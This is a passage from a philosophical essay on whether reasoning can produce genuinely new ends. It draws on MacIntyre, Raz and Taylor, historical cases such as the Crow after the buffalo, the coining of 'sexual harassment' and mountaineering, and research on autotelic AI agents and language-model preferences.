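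Sometimes the members of a tradition cannot find a solution. If they learn a rival tradition thoroughly, which MacIntyre compared to learning a second first language, they may discover that it explains their failure better than they can. Their inherited standards then give them reason to replace their tradition with the rival, even though this breaks the continuity that the third condition requires.

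MacIntyre doesn't say how long people should wait before giving up on a tradition. A loyal member can always hope that someone will find the answer next year. His account also requires members who can recognise their tradition's failure, and the members of some traditions expect so little of the world that nothing would count as a crisis.

### Values that come into existence

People in a crisis revise their view of what is good, but that good may have already existed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Practice of Value* (2001) that some values do not exist until social practices create them. He thought it odd to suppose that the excellence of opera existed before any operas did, or that Haydn discovered a previously unnoticed form of excellence when he transformed the string quartet.

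For Raz, a practice sustains a value if people behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and do so because they believe that what they are doing is worthwhile. They may misunderstand the value or mistake it for something else. The Florentines who staged the first operas around 1600 hoped to revive Greek tragedy, which they believed the Greeks had sung throughout. By Raz's definition, they could still help create the value of opera.

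Raz denied that this makes values relative to societies, because once a value exists, it applies everywhere. People can still appreciate Greek tragedy, for example, long after the practices that produced it have disappeared. Practices can also sustain things that aren't good. Those that made close friendship possible also allowed new kinds of betrayal, and a whole society may be wrong about which of its customs are worthwhile. Raz also distinguished his thesis from the view that values are conventions. Flowers are a suitable birthday present partly because other people think so, but that isn't why lilies are beautiful.

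Raz made exceptions for the pleasures of the senses, the beauty of nature, conditions such as freedom, and the value of people themselves. So the nurse's stream could have been beautiful before anyone was there to see it. But he thought such things can give meaning to a life only as part of something cultural. The sound of running water is pleasant for a few minutes, whereas restoring a stream with other people can occupy someone throughout retirement. Similarly, he observed that being a teacher can help make a life meaningful in a way that not being a murderer cannot.

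Raz's account also helps with the worry that new ends are only recombinations. A romantic comedy may be optimistic, well plotted and generous about people, and so may a domestic drama. Part of what is good about the comedy is how it combines these qualities. Suppose a woman loves poetry and music but has never cared how a melody can change the meaning of a line. If opera teaches her to care about that, the combination has given her something to value that she didn't value in either of its parts.

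Korsgaard's comment on the lectures, *The Dependence of Value on Humanity* (2003), begins from Kant's claim that the power to set ends is the fundamental characteristic of humanity, and concludes that humanity is the ultimate source of value. This suggests that the Florentines' own rational choice could have made an opera worth staging before there was any practice of opera. Raz would have disagreed. As his colleague John Finnis explains, he held that merely having an end gives a person no reason to pursue it, and that the reason must come from whatever makes the end worth having. So the Florentines needed some reason to think that a sung play was a good idea. In reply to his critics, Raz said that he was trying to explain the concepts central to practical thought, and that he was not confident of the ideal of a naturalistic view of the world. He did not think he had to construct values from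 something more basic.

Pippin and Bernard Williams also commented, focusing more on the social and historical conditions of value, and Williams largely agreed with Pippin. Williams had argued decades earlier that some past ways of life are no longer real options. Nobody today can live as a medieval samurai, however much he admires them, because the society that made such a life possible no longer exists. This is compatible with Raz's claim that values outlast their practices, but it means that a surviving value can't always be adopted as an end. A modern reader can learn from old books what was fine about a samurai's loyalty, but he can't make that loyalty the centre of his life because he has no lord to serve.

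### Putting an unclear concern into words

People can have some things before they have a concept of them. Finnis reports Raz's view that a society can have law without having the concept of law, although people who lack the concept of a gift probably cannot give one. If Charles Taylor was right, people's concerns fall between these two cases. In the essay *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he argued that a person often has a vague sense that something matters, and that putting this sense into words partly changes it, whereas calling a table brown does not change the table. Laidlaw (2023) groups Taylor with Williams as philosophers who thought that history, culture and personal experience affect the goods in people's lives.

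Suppose the nurse is bothered by the stream before she can say why. If she decides that it is untidy, she will notice the bottles and nettles and want to clear them away. If she decides that it is sick, she will notice the lack of fish, and the nettles may stop bothering her. The same unease can thus lead to different projects. She inherited both words from her language and upbringing, but no rule for choosing between them. Sometimes no suitable word exists, as when women in the 1970s had to coin "sexual harassment".

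Taylor held that such descriptions can be more or less faithful, and that people can deceive themselves with them, even though a description can also change what a person feels. If the nurse talks about the stream as a patient for long enough, she may end up feeling as if it were one. But she can partly check her descriptions. If she clears every bottle and nettle and is just as uneasy afterwards, "untidy" was probably the wrong word. If she is satisfied, the check is less reliable, because she might have talked herself into it. Still, the check shows that she is doing more than choosing a label, and also more than reporting a concern that was already complete. Specification also left room for something between finding an end and stipulating one, and Taylor's account describes one form this can take.

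### Starting from a tradition and staying in one

The sceptic's three claims are largely true of how people begin. To get from there to the conclusion that nobody can form a new end, the sceptic needs an extra premise:

1. Every agent starts from a tradition.
2. Whatever an agent can reach from a tradition is already part of it.
3. So no agent can go beyond a tradition.

The second premise is false of most things that people inherit. Everyone learns to speak from other people, but most people regularly say things that nobody has said before. Speakers of Latin turned it into French over many generations, even though each generation learned its language from its parents. The sceptic could make the weaker claim that every end bears some trace of what came before it. That is very likely true, but it doesn't rule out new ends, just as the many traces of Latin in French don't stop French from being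 a different language.

A tradition also doesn't settle everything for those who stay inside it. Raz thought that a practice often supports two incompatible accounts of its standards equally well. He compared these to two pianists' interpretations of the same Schubert sonata, each excellent and each revealing something about the pianist. If one account becomes widely accepted, the practice changes, and a question that had been open is now settled by a new rule. This can happen so gradually that nobody notices. A practice can also change because somebody likes a variation on the usual way of doing things and others adopt it.

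Most people also have more than one tradition to start from. *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* quotes Williams describing ordinary ethical understanding as a complex tradition "with many different religious and other social strands". MacIntyre's main example of someone who learned two traditions from the inside was Thomas Aquinas, who knew both the theology descended from Augustine and the newly recovered works of Aristotle. Aquinas agreed with Aristotle that everyone seeks happiness, but argued that nothing in this life can make anyone completely happy, and that Aristotle had therefore described only an imperfect form of happiness.

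Aquinas inherited both traditions but not a way of combining them, and many of his contemporaries thought they could not be combined. Raz gives a similar example, Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, which is neither quite a novel nor quite a documentary. Readers judge it by the standards of both, and have to ask whether each departure from them is arbitrary or improves the book. A person with two sets of standards can use each to criticise the other, though having both can also encourage her to pick whichever suits her at the time. Oakeshott, in a passage quoted in Law & Liberty, hoped that studying other peoples' politics would leave us "stimulated, but not intoxicated" by their manners.

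Founders of new practices are the hardest cases for the sceptic, because they have no experts in the practice to learn from. In December 1891, James Naismith, a teacher in Springfield, Massachusetts, needed an indoor game to occupy a restless class over the winter. He borrowed elements of existing games, nailed up two peach baskets and wrote thirteen rules. If anyone created basketball, Naismith did, but his own end was fairly ordinary, and much of what players now love about the game was not in his rules. Those rules did not allow running with the ball, and players later developed dribbling.

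This agrees with Raz's view that revolutionaries' visions seldom come true as intended. He argued that new forms of the good need many repeated actions and interactions before they are definite enough for people to pursue deliberately, and by then they have usually changed. A practice can therefore produce ends that no one has had before, but many people may share the credit for them. Naismith reasoned about a game without foreseeing its goods, and most of the players who discovered those goods were trying to get past an opponent.

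Someone still authors a new end in such cases. At some point a player noticed that dribbling was worth doing well for its own sake, and began to practise it when there was no game to win. The player had inherited the game, its rules and probably a taste for winning, but none of these included that end. But a player could also rely on everything else in life staying much the same while the game changed, whereas the Crow could not, because their whole way of life collapsed in the nineteenth century.

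## Historical cases of new ends and new moral concepts

The Crow lived on the northern Great Plains, where they hunted buffalo and fought neighbouring peoples for hunting land. By the 1880s they had moved to a reservation, where the authorities prohibited war, and hunting had become almost impossible (Webb, 2025, *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy*). If people can reason their way to new ends, some of the best evidence should come from a people whose old ends had stopped making sense. We can compare the Crow with two less desperate cases. In 1975 a group of women in Ithaca, New York, named sexual harassment, and over several centuries some Europeans came to climb mountains for its own sake. In each case we can ask what people inherited, what they added, whether reasoning produced the change, and whether they only recombined things they already valued.

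### Courage after the buffalo

Plenty Coups, the last great traditional chief of the Crow, told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman, in the late 1920s. He would not talk about the time after the buffalo went away. "After this nothing happened," he said. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear asked what his words could mean if they were true, and not just an expression of grief.

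His answer depends on the practice of counting coups, which Charles Taylor explains in The New York Review of Books. A Crow warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy, and then had to hold that line or die. This forced the enemy to recognise a boundary, which mattered a great deal to nomads whose hunting grounds moved when they did. Other honours depended on war too. Both girls and boys got their names from famous exploits, and people prayed mainly for success in battle.

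On the reservation, a Crow man could not even try and fail to count coups. Lear compared two ways it could be impossible to order a buffalo burger. The restaurant may have run out of buffalo, or restaurants may no longer exist, in which case nothing anyone says will count as ordering. The Crow's situation was like the second case. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but he would not be defending anything. The Crow had had very definite ideas of courage, and now nobody could use them to decide what to do.

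Plenty Coups did have a dream from before the collapse to guide him. When he was nine or ten, he went into the mountains alone to seek a vision, as Crow boys normally did. In the dream, as Hauerwas and Toole (2007) recount in their review of *Radical Hope*, the buffalo disappeared into a hole in the ground and spotted cattle came out. Then a storm flattened a forest, leaving only the tree where the chickadee had its lodge. The Crow already admired this small bird for listening to others and learning from their successes and failures. *The Chickadee Dream* (Shuvera, 2017) describes how the elders together interpreted the dream to mean that white people would take over the country. One elder pointed out that whites had beaten every tribe that fought them, and said the Crow might avoid the same defeat and keep their lands by listening as the chickadee does.

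Plenty Coups later allied the Crow with the US army against the Sioux and the Cheyenne and led his people into farming. He encouraged the young to go to university, because he thought whites could not oppress the Crow with knowledge that the Crow shared. In the early twentieth century he led delegations to Washington that successfully lobbied for the Crow to keep control of large territories.

Lear called Plenty Coups's attitude "radical hope", which is hope for "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". Plenty Coups hoped that the Crow would one day flourish again as Crow, though neither he nor anyone else had the concepts to say what that would be like. Callard's music student also works towards a good that she cannot yet describe, but she can watch people who already enjoy it, whereas nobody had ever lived the life that Plenty Coups hoped for. Lear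 argued that Plenty Coups needed courage to pursue that life, in a thinner sense than the traditional Crow one. He had to look clearly at a frightening situation and take risks for something worthwhile, but he did not have to be on a battlefield.

The Crow may not have acquired a new end. Plenty Coups said they chose the alliance because nothing else was likely to save their country, and an instrumentalist could explain the farming and the universities in the same way. The vision quest, the interpretation of dreams in council and the respect for the chickadee were all old. Lear himself concluded that Plenty Coups had offered the Crow a "traditional way of going forward" (quoted in Chokr's 2007 review of the book).

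The best candidate for something new is the change in what made a Crow life admirable. Listening had been a minor virtue compared with those of the warrior, and now it had to be a central one. Admiring a good listener doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of life, and the dream left open what the Crow would learn by listening. So although the change could be called recombination, since the Crow already valued both kinds of virtue, they still had to find new ends using the way of looking for them that they had inherited.

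Lear thought he saw a result about a century later. In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he described the first exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum to have a Crow curator. The curator, Nina Sanders, had struggled for a year over what to show and who should decide. At a Crow ceremony to celebrate the exhibition, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." The comparison was a good one, though it may have been no more than a generous compliment. Counting coups had always meant making outsiders recognise a boundary, and Sanders had made a museum recognise that the Crow would tell their own story. Plenty Coups could not have deduced this use of the phrase from the one he grew up with.

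Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objected that Lear had confused two kinds of loss. If a man's lover dies, his old life becomes impossible, but he still understands it and wants it back. If he falls out of love, he can no longer see what he saw in her. Dreyfus thought that only the second kind of loss makes a way of life unintelligible, and that both of Lear's restaurant examples are of the first kind, since people can miss restaurants. Lear replied, in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), that he meant practical intelligibility, which people overlook when they think in terms of theoretical reason. An old warrior might explain counting coups well to Linderman and still be unable to use the idea to decide what to do the next morning. If that was the Crow's position, they still knew what had been good about the old life and could reason from it.

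Webb worries that radical hope may be hard to distinguish from wishful thinking, collaboration, or simply putting up with things. The Sioux chief Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. He supported the Ghost Dance, a ritual whose followers expected it to remove the whites and bring back the buffalo. Lear thought that its followers had mistaken a wish for reality, and Taylor agrees that Plenty Coups saw his situation more clearly. The elders' argument supports this, because they reasoned from what had happened to other tribes, which a wishful thinker would probably have ignored. The Crow's success in keeping some of their land is weaker evidence, because it shows only that they achieved an end they already had.

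Chokr asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow, which is the continuity dilemma applied to a whole people. The historian Richard White, writing about the Sioux in the London Review of Books, rejects the assumption that a people must either keep its traditional culture or lose it. He points out that being Sioux meant something different in 1650, 1750, 1850 and 1950.

The case is also poorly documented. Plenty Coups refused to talk about the years in which new ends would have formed. Lear wrote that he was not primarily concerned with what happened to the Crow, and he said in the interview that he did not know what Plenty Coups really meant. Hauerwas and Toole point out that Lear left out the many Crow and Sioux who found hope by converting to Christianity. Plenty Coups himself accepted baptism. Lear's account of how people could reason beyond a ruined way of life is therefore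 compatible with the record, but some of the Crow may have adopted new ends from missionaries.

### Naming sexual harassment

We know more about how a few women in Ithaca arrived at a new moral concept. Carmita Wood had worked for eight years at Cornell University, most recently in its nuclear physics department, where a professor kept making sexual advances to her. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and eventually quit. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left. Wood "was at a loss" to describe it, according to Susan Brownmiller, quoted in BroadAgenda. She gave personal reasons, and the state turned down her claim.

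In 1975 she went for help to Lin Farley, who belonged to a feminist discussion group, and every woman in the group turned out to have been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. According to Brownmiller, they considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but they wanted a term that would cover subtle as well as blatant behaviour, and somebody suggested "harassment".

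Miranda Fricker made the case well known among philosophers in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where she used it to illustrate what she called hermeneutical injustice. This occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in understanding her own experience. As *Whose hermeneutical marginalization* explains, Fricker counts this as an injustice only if it results from the marginalisation of a group the person belongs to. On her account, Wood had no term to give the official because women had had too little say in shaping the common language. A tradition can therefore lack concepts that many of its members need. Critics reply that Fricker overlooked what women of colour had already done to resist harassment at work, so the gap may have been wider in official language than among the women themselves.

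Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation* (2024) begins with this coinage and several others, including "genocide", which the lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined in 1942, and "sexism", which dates from the 1960s. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), Congdon says that he thinks such terms can both describe moral facts that were already complete and help to transform them. Like Taylor, he holds that putting a half-understood experience into words can change it.

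The professor must have wronged Wood before the group found a word for it, or the women would have had nothing to recognise in one another's stories. Congdon accepts that humiliation and domination already existed and justified the women's criticism. In a passage reproduced in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he discusses a stronger claim by the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams. She argues that people have always had the concepts they needed to condemn the subordination of women, such as justice and dignity, but have misinterpreted them or failed to act on them. If she is right, the women in Ithaca were applying values they already had to facts that had been neglected.

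But a wrong can exist before anyone aims to abolish it. Many women wanted their own bosses to leave them alone, but it would have been hard for them to aim together at workplaces free of sexual harassment when they had no shared idea of what that was. Once they had one, a secretary could complain of sexual harassment, and a union could ask for a rule against it. People also came to regard freedom from such treatment as part of being treated fairly at work, where many had seen it as a matter of luck with one's boss. Their idea of fair treatment grew, much as the nurse's idea of doing good grew to include the health of a stream.

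Kristina Gehrman, a contributor to the Syndicate symposium, describes this as creating new specifications of the good. She discusses Congdon's example from E. M. Forster's novel *Maurice*, in which two men in early twentieth-century England try to understand what they feel for each other. Once they can think of it as a love affair, they can form intentions they could not have formed before, such as to write a love letter or to be faithful. They still cannot live together openly, because a couple cannot make that possible without a movement. Congdon replies that specifying an end and pursuing it may happen at the same time, since Maurice may learn what it means to write a love letter by writing one.

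A woman in Ithaca who was miserable at work might have supposed that she was oversensitive or that her boss was unusually bad. Once every woman in the room had a similar story about a different boss, both explanations became much less likely. This reasoning resembles Millgram's practical induction, except that the women pooled their experiences and were learning what to reject. They then tested possible names against those experiences and discarded the ones that were too narrow.

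The women who coined the term "sexual harassment" combined two familiar words, and they surely cared about dignity already, so a sceptic could say that they valued nothing new. But caring about dignity does not tell anyone exactly which behaviour to include. People who agree that a boss may not demand sex in return for a promotion still disagree about jokes, or about a second invitation to dinner. The women's old values gave them good reason to adopt the new end but left them to work out much of its content.

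Congdon goes further and denies that morality has any unchanging core. Mason, in a review of *Moral Articulation*, finds this plausible for humiliation, which depends partly on how people understand it, but not for murder or inflicting pain. She also points out that an ordinary realist can accept that people change their society and then need new concepts for it. Congdon's view is distinctive because he thinks discovering a value and developing it are inseparable. The two seem separable in Wood's case, where the professor's behaviour was wrong, the women named it, and then people demanded that employers stop it. The case therefore supports the possibility of new ends better than it supports Congdon's theory of value.

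New concepts can also make things worse. Gehrman mentions people who object to same-sex marriage because they think marriage itself is patriarchal. They may be wrong, but nobody could find out for certain until same-sex couples had married, and by then it would be too late to undo the change. Mark Hopwood, another contributor, thinks Congdon needs a standard of goodness beyond human nature. If people can reshape human nature, they cannot use it alone to judge whether they have improved it.

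### Climbing mountains for the sake of climbing

The origins of mountaineering are harder to identify, because people did not take it up to right a wrong or to survive a catastrophe. The first difficulty is to establish what changed. *Mountain Gloom and Mountain Glory: The Genealogy of an Idea*, by the historian Dawn Hollis, quotes the literary scholar Marjorie Hope Nicolson, who in 1959 set out to solve "a basic problem in the history of taste". According to Nicolson, seventeenth-century English writers saw mountains as ugly lumps and signs of God's anger, yet less than two centuries later the Romantic poets wrote ecstatically about them. She traced the change to new ideas in science and theology, which led people to admire vastness where they had once looked for order and proportion.

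One of her main sources was Thomas Burnet, a clergyman who crossed the Alps in the 1670s. He decided that mountains were not part of God's original design for the world but wreckage from Noah's flood. But Alpinist's *Rethinking Mountain Gloom* quotes him as writing that there was "something august and stately in the Air of these things".

Hollis thinks that Nicolson exaggerated the change. In a post for the University of St Andrews, she reports that she found many Europeans enthusiastic about mountains before the modern period in travel books, poems and scientific debates. Historians have treated Burnet's low opinion of mountains as typical of his age, but his book provoked a great many replies, some deliberately insulting. *Dispelling mountain gloom* (2017), a post on the blog One Hundred Mountains, accepts that earlier Europeans did not generally dislike mountains, but argues that something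 must have changed around 1800. Mapmakers had marked the Matterhorn since perhaps 1545, but Hans Conrad Escher von der Linth painted the first full portrait of it on 14 August 1806, during a geological tour.

Both sides may be right, because people can love mountains without wanting to climb them. Donovan makes the same distinction in a review of Hollis's *Mountains before Mountaineering*, saying that people valued mountains before they became obsessed with summits. The wish to climb mountains is a more promising example of a new final end than the love of them.

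Mont Blanc was important in the development of mountaineering. According to Thorpe (2013), a review of Peter Hansen's history *The Summits of Modern Man*, the geologist Horace-Bénédict de Saussure offered a reward for the first ascent, although he thought it impossible. In 1786 Jacques Balmat, a crystal hunter, and Michel-Gabriel Paccard, a doctor, reached the top, and Saussure followed the next year with his instruments. At this stage climbing was at least partly a means to money, fame or measurements. But by the 1860s the English climber Leslie Stephen was making fun of people who expected mountaineers to bring back scientific observations.

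We can check whether climbing had become an end in itself by asking what the older motives would have led people to do. A scientist who wants readings from a summit, or a traveller who wants the view, should take the easiest way up. A lover of the sublime enjoys terror, but Edmund Burke, whose 1757 theory of the sublime centred on terror, thought it delightful only at a certain distance, which a climber on a rock face does not have. Yet climbers came to choose hard routes up mountains that also had easy ones. Some wanted the fame of being first up a new route, but this brought fame only because other climbers already thought hard routes were worth climbing. Science, travel and the sublime explain why people went to the mountains, but even together they do not explain why climbers preferred hard routes.

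It is less clear that anyone reached the new end by reasoning. Individual climbers may have gone up for the view and discovered they liked the climbing, as Millgram's Michelle discovered she liked reviving trees. Later climbers could learn the end from clubs and guides, much as MacIntyre's child learned to love chess. Perhaps nobody deliberated about whether hard climbing was worth pursuing for its own sake until many people were already pursuing it that way.

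Hansen distrusts attempts to find the first person who climbed a mountain for pleasure. *The Summits of Modern Man by Peter Hansen*, in Society and Space, explains that he is interested in the idea that "modern man stands alone on the summit", independent of everyone else. In 1860 the historian Jacob Burckhardt called the poet Petrarch the first modern man because he had climbed a mountain in 1336 to enjoy the scenery. Readers had paid little attention to that climb for five hundred years. Hansen also connects the ascent of Mont Blanc with local disputes over sovereignty and political rights, which are easy to forget if one pictures a solitary hero. Another early climber, the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner, resolved in 1541 to climb at least one mountain a year, partly for pleasure, but he did not start a sport.

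### Working backwards from what lasted

Looking for historical examples of new ends carries the same risk that Burckhardt ran, because the examples that come to mind are the ones later generations adopted. People have also coined moral terms that nobody else used and devoted themselves to pursuits that died with them. Three cases chosen for their success cannot show how often reasoning leads to new ends, or how often those ends turn out to be good. But one clear counterexample would refute the claim that reasoning can never produce a new end.

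The naming of sexual harassment comes closest, because we know some of the women's reasons and which alternatives they rejected. But Brownmiller's account appeared in 1999, more than twenty years later, and people tend to remember their reasoning as tidier than it was. Records of what people said and did are also imperfect evidence of what they valued for its own sake. For example, a Victorian climber who told his club that he loved difficult rock may have cared mostly about impressing its members.

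Like basketball, these ends came from many people. Wood brought a problem, the group recognised a pattern, somebody thought of a word, and lawyers and campaigners later worked out much of what it covered. Plenty Coups seems closer to having formed a new end alone, but he relied on the elders to interpret his dream and on other Crow to work out what listening like the chickadee would involve. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a community can form a new end than of what one person could do alone.

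The ideal way to separate what people added from what they inherited would be to list everything they started with, remove part of it, and see whether they still arrived at the same end. Historians cannot do this for the Crow, the women of Ithaca or the climbers on Mont Blanc.

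## How artificial agents generate goals

People who build artificial agents decide what goes into them, and they routinely remove part of what an agent started with and run it again. Their experiments show fairly clearly what recombination can achieve, but they provide less evidence about whether an agent can come to value something new.

Most artificial agents get their goals from people. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score, and a designer usually writes the rule that awards the score. An agent can be very independent and still get its goals this way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe an AI agent's autonomy as its capacity to act without external direction or control. A driverless taxi has plenty of autonomy in this sense, even though the passenger chooses the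 destination.

An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", is an artificial agent built to generate and pursue its own goals. It needs four things:

1. a way to represent goals;
2. a way to propose goals that nobody has given it;
3. a test of whether it has achieved a goal;
4. a basis for preferring one goal to another.

People do all this without noticing. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space in a supermarket car park. He could describe the goal, had thought of it himself, could tick off the spaces, and preferred it to other things he could have done there.

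### Swapping words

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early autotelic agent called IMAGINE. It controls a hand in a simple simulated world, where each scene contains three objects, such as dogs, cactuses or sofas. The hand can move about and pick things up. It can also make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and plants grow by bringing them water.

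A second program stands in for a parent and describes in short sentences what the hand has just achieved. IMAGINE stores these sentences as possible goals. By comparing them with the scenes they describe, it also learns to test whether a scene satisfies a sentence. It then makes new goals in three steps:

1. It finds two sentences that differ by one word, such as "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion".
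2. It treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable.
3. It swaps them in another sentence, so that "grasp green tree" becomes "grow green tree".

The researchers withheld the goal of growing plants, and others like it, so the parent program never mentioned them. Agents that invented goals succeeded at the withheld goals 76% of the time on average, compared with 51% for agents that did not. Before they invented any goals, the agents brought plants food as often as water, as they would for animals. When they started practising on plants, their own test of success rewarded them only for bringing water, and they gradually brought more of it.

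The researchers then limited the parent program to a tenth of the episodes. Agents that invented goals did about as well on the withheld goals as agents that always had the program but invented none, so invention made up for much of the missing instruction. But random strings of words did not help with the withheld goals, and invention did not help when the part of the agent that chose its actions took in the whole scene at once instead of handling each object separately. The agents therefore benefited from inventing goals only because their designers had built in the assumption that what works on one object may work on another.

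IMAGINE's goal "Grow green tree" was new to the agent and had not come from its teacher. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), a later discussion of IMAGINE, credits it with generating creative goals its tutor never mentioned, but adds that it handles only simplified sentences built on patterns. The goal was purely a recombination, and the designers' grammar already contained all 256 goals that an agent could achieve. More than half of the goals IMAGINE invented were impossible, and it sometimes tried to feed furniture. Because it picked its goals at random, it had no basis for preferring a goal about trees to one about lions.

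### Asking a language model

People get most of their goals from other people. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) tried to give an agent a similar source of goals, using ChatGPT as a crude substitute for human culture. The agent works in a text-based simulation of a kitchen, and nobody gives it a list of goals. After each episode, ChatGPT describes what the agent achieved, and each description becomes a goal that the agent can pursue later. ChatGPT also judges whether the agent has succeeded. After 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT starts to propose more ambitious goals, each combining two to four that the agent has already achieved.

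In 10,000 episodes the agent collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions, including "waste food" and "choose to place an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter". That count somewhat overstates the variety, because "grab" and "pick up" were treated as different. The ambitious goals were nearly all meals, which the researchers attributed to the kitchen setting. When ChatGPT judged 100 episodes that people had also checked, it missed 9% of the successes and counted 9% of the failures as successes.

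Removing the part of the system designed to propose goals, which used ChatGPT, made the agent's goals only slightly less varied. The eleven examples that people wrote for the instructions on describing episodes had a much larger effect. The variety of goals increased greatly when the researchers replaced simple examples, such as roasting a white onion, with more abstract ones, such as finding out whether there was anything on the keyholder.

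This agent is more like a newcomer to one of MacIntyre's practices than the practice's founder. It can express far more goals than IMAGINE, but both the goals and the standard for judging whether they have been achieved come from a model trained on what people have written.

### The games people invent

Davidson and colleagues began by placing people in a simulation of a child's bedroom, full of balls, blocks and other objects, and asking each of them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They translated the 98 usable games by hand into short programs, each of which represents the game's goal and tests for success by tracking the player's actions and computing a score. For example, a program for throwing balls into a bin would add a point whenever the player holds a ball, the ball then moves unheld, and it comes to rest in the bin.

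Writing the games this way made it possible to count how often people reused the same parts. The five most common structures made up almost half of all occurrences, but 63 of the 126 different structures appeared only once. One participant, for example, wanted players to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

The researchers then built a system to generate new games. It scores a game *g* with the formula

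*f*(*g*) = *θ* · *φ*(*g*),

where *φ*(*g*) is a list of 89 features of the game, such as how closely its parts are related, and *θ* is a list of weights. The system learned the weights by comparing the 98 real games with about 100,000 damaged copies and making the real ones score higher. To find new games, it repeatedly changes part of a program or exchanges parts between two programs. It sorts the results into 2,000 categories, according to features such as how much throwing or stacking they involve, and keeps the best-scoring game in each. The games people had invented fell into only 47 of these categories.

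A hundred new participants then rated games without knowing which ones people had invented, giving 892 sets of ratings. When the system's games came from the same categories as people's games, their ratings did not differ significantly on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like they seemed. Raters found the system's games from categories that no participant had used harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like, though not significantly less creative. Each part of these games usually made sense, but the parts did not always fit together. For example, one game combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no obvious reason.

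So recombination worked well for games similar to those people had already created and less well for games that differed more. The raters often disagreed with one another, so the comparison may have missed small differences. The formula also favored conventional games, since the raters found higher-scoring games more fun and more human-like but less creative.

Davidson and colleagues also came close to testing whether a system can reach goals it has not seen, an experiment that historians cannot do. When they trained the scoring formula on only 78 of the 98 games, the system did about as well, even in the categories of the games they had held back. It did much worse when they stopped it from exchanging parts between programs. This is good evidence that a system can reach some human-like goals by recombination without having seen them.

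But the researchers had developed the programming language using all the participants' games. They started with an existing language for planning problems and added to it whenever someone's game contained something it could not express. The system could not extend the language in this way and could only write in it. The researchers left out one game, which referred to the experiment's own controls, because they considered it too complex to model. They also say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. The nurse's goal "to do some good" would be harder still, because she had to specify it before she could test whether she was succeeding.

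| | IMAGINE | Kitchen agent | Game generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing goals | Sentences in the designers' grammar | Any English description | Programs in the designers' language |
| Proposing goals | Word swaps, by a fixed rule | ChatGPT, with examples from the designers | Random changes and exchanges of parts |
| Testing success | Learned from the parent program's descriptions | ChatGPT's judgment | Part of each program |
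| Preferring one goal to another | None; it picks at random | Left to ChatGPT, or random | Learned resemblance to people's games |

The last row contains the least that could count as the system's own. The game generator does not play the games it produces. Other agents have reasons to prefer some goals, such as curiosity or a bonus for goals they are getting better at achieving, but their designers chose those reasons.

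### Choosing what to learn

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared how five language models and 175 people chose between goals when nobody told them which to prefer. In each of 144 rounds of a potion-brewing game, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its ingredients and their order. The human participants earned no extra pay for learning the recipes. A surprise test at the end covered all six.

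People tended to work out one recipe after another and then rehearse them in turn. They brewed the potion they had chosen 40% of the time and scored 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did much worse on the test, because they kept returning to recipes they already knew. Three of the five models favoured whichever potion came first in the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes and behaved more like people, although it still spread its choices less evenly. Separate runs of the same model also differed from one another much less than people did.

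These models date from 2025, and Gemini's results suggest that others may come to choose more like people do. Testing the newer GPT-5.4 on the same screen that the human participants had used did not change the researchers' conclusions. The experiment tests how agents select goals, not how they invent them, since all six goals came with the game. Still, being at the top of a list is hardly a reason to choose a potion, even if it causes an agent to choose it.

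### Where a language model's preferences come from

Language models do express preferences about much larger matters. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They then represented each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

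*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability. If *μ*ₓ is 1, *μ*ᵧ is 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. They seldom preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*; for the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed such a cycle. The models had some preferences that no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models. They also found that larger models had similar preferences, and suggested that this was because the models had learned from much the same text. If so, the models inherited their preferences from that text, even though nobody chose them.

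Later experiments found the preferences less orderly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models still prefer an outcome when it improves. For example, someone who would rather have a garden than a car should still choose the garden if it gets more sun. Each outcome had seven versions, from worst to best. GPT-5.4 passed in only 41% of cases without reasoning first and 59% with it, and a smaller version of the model did better. The test is strict, because one small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure.

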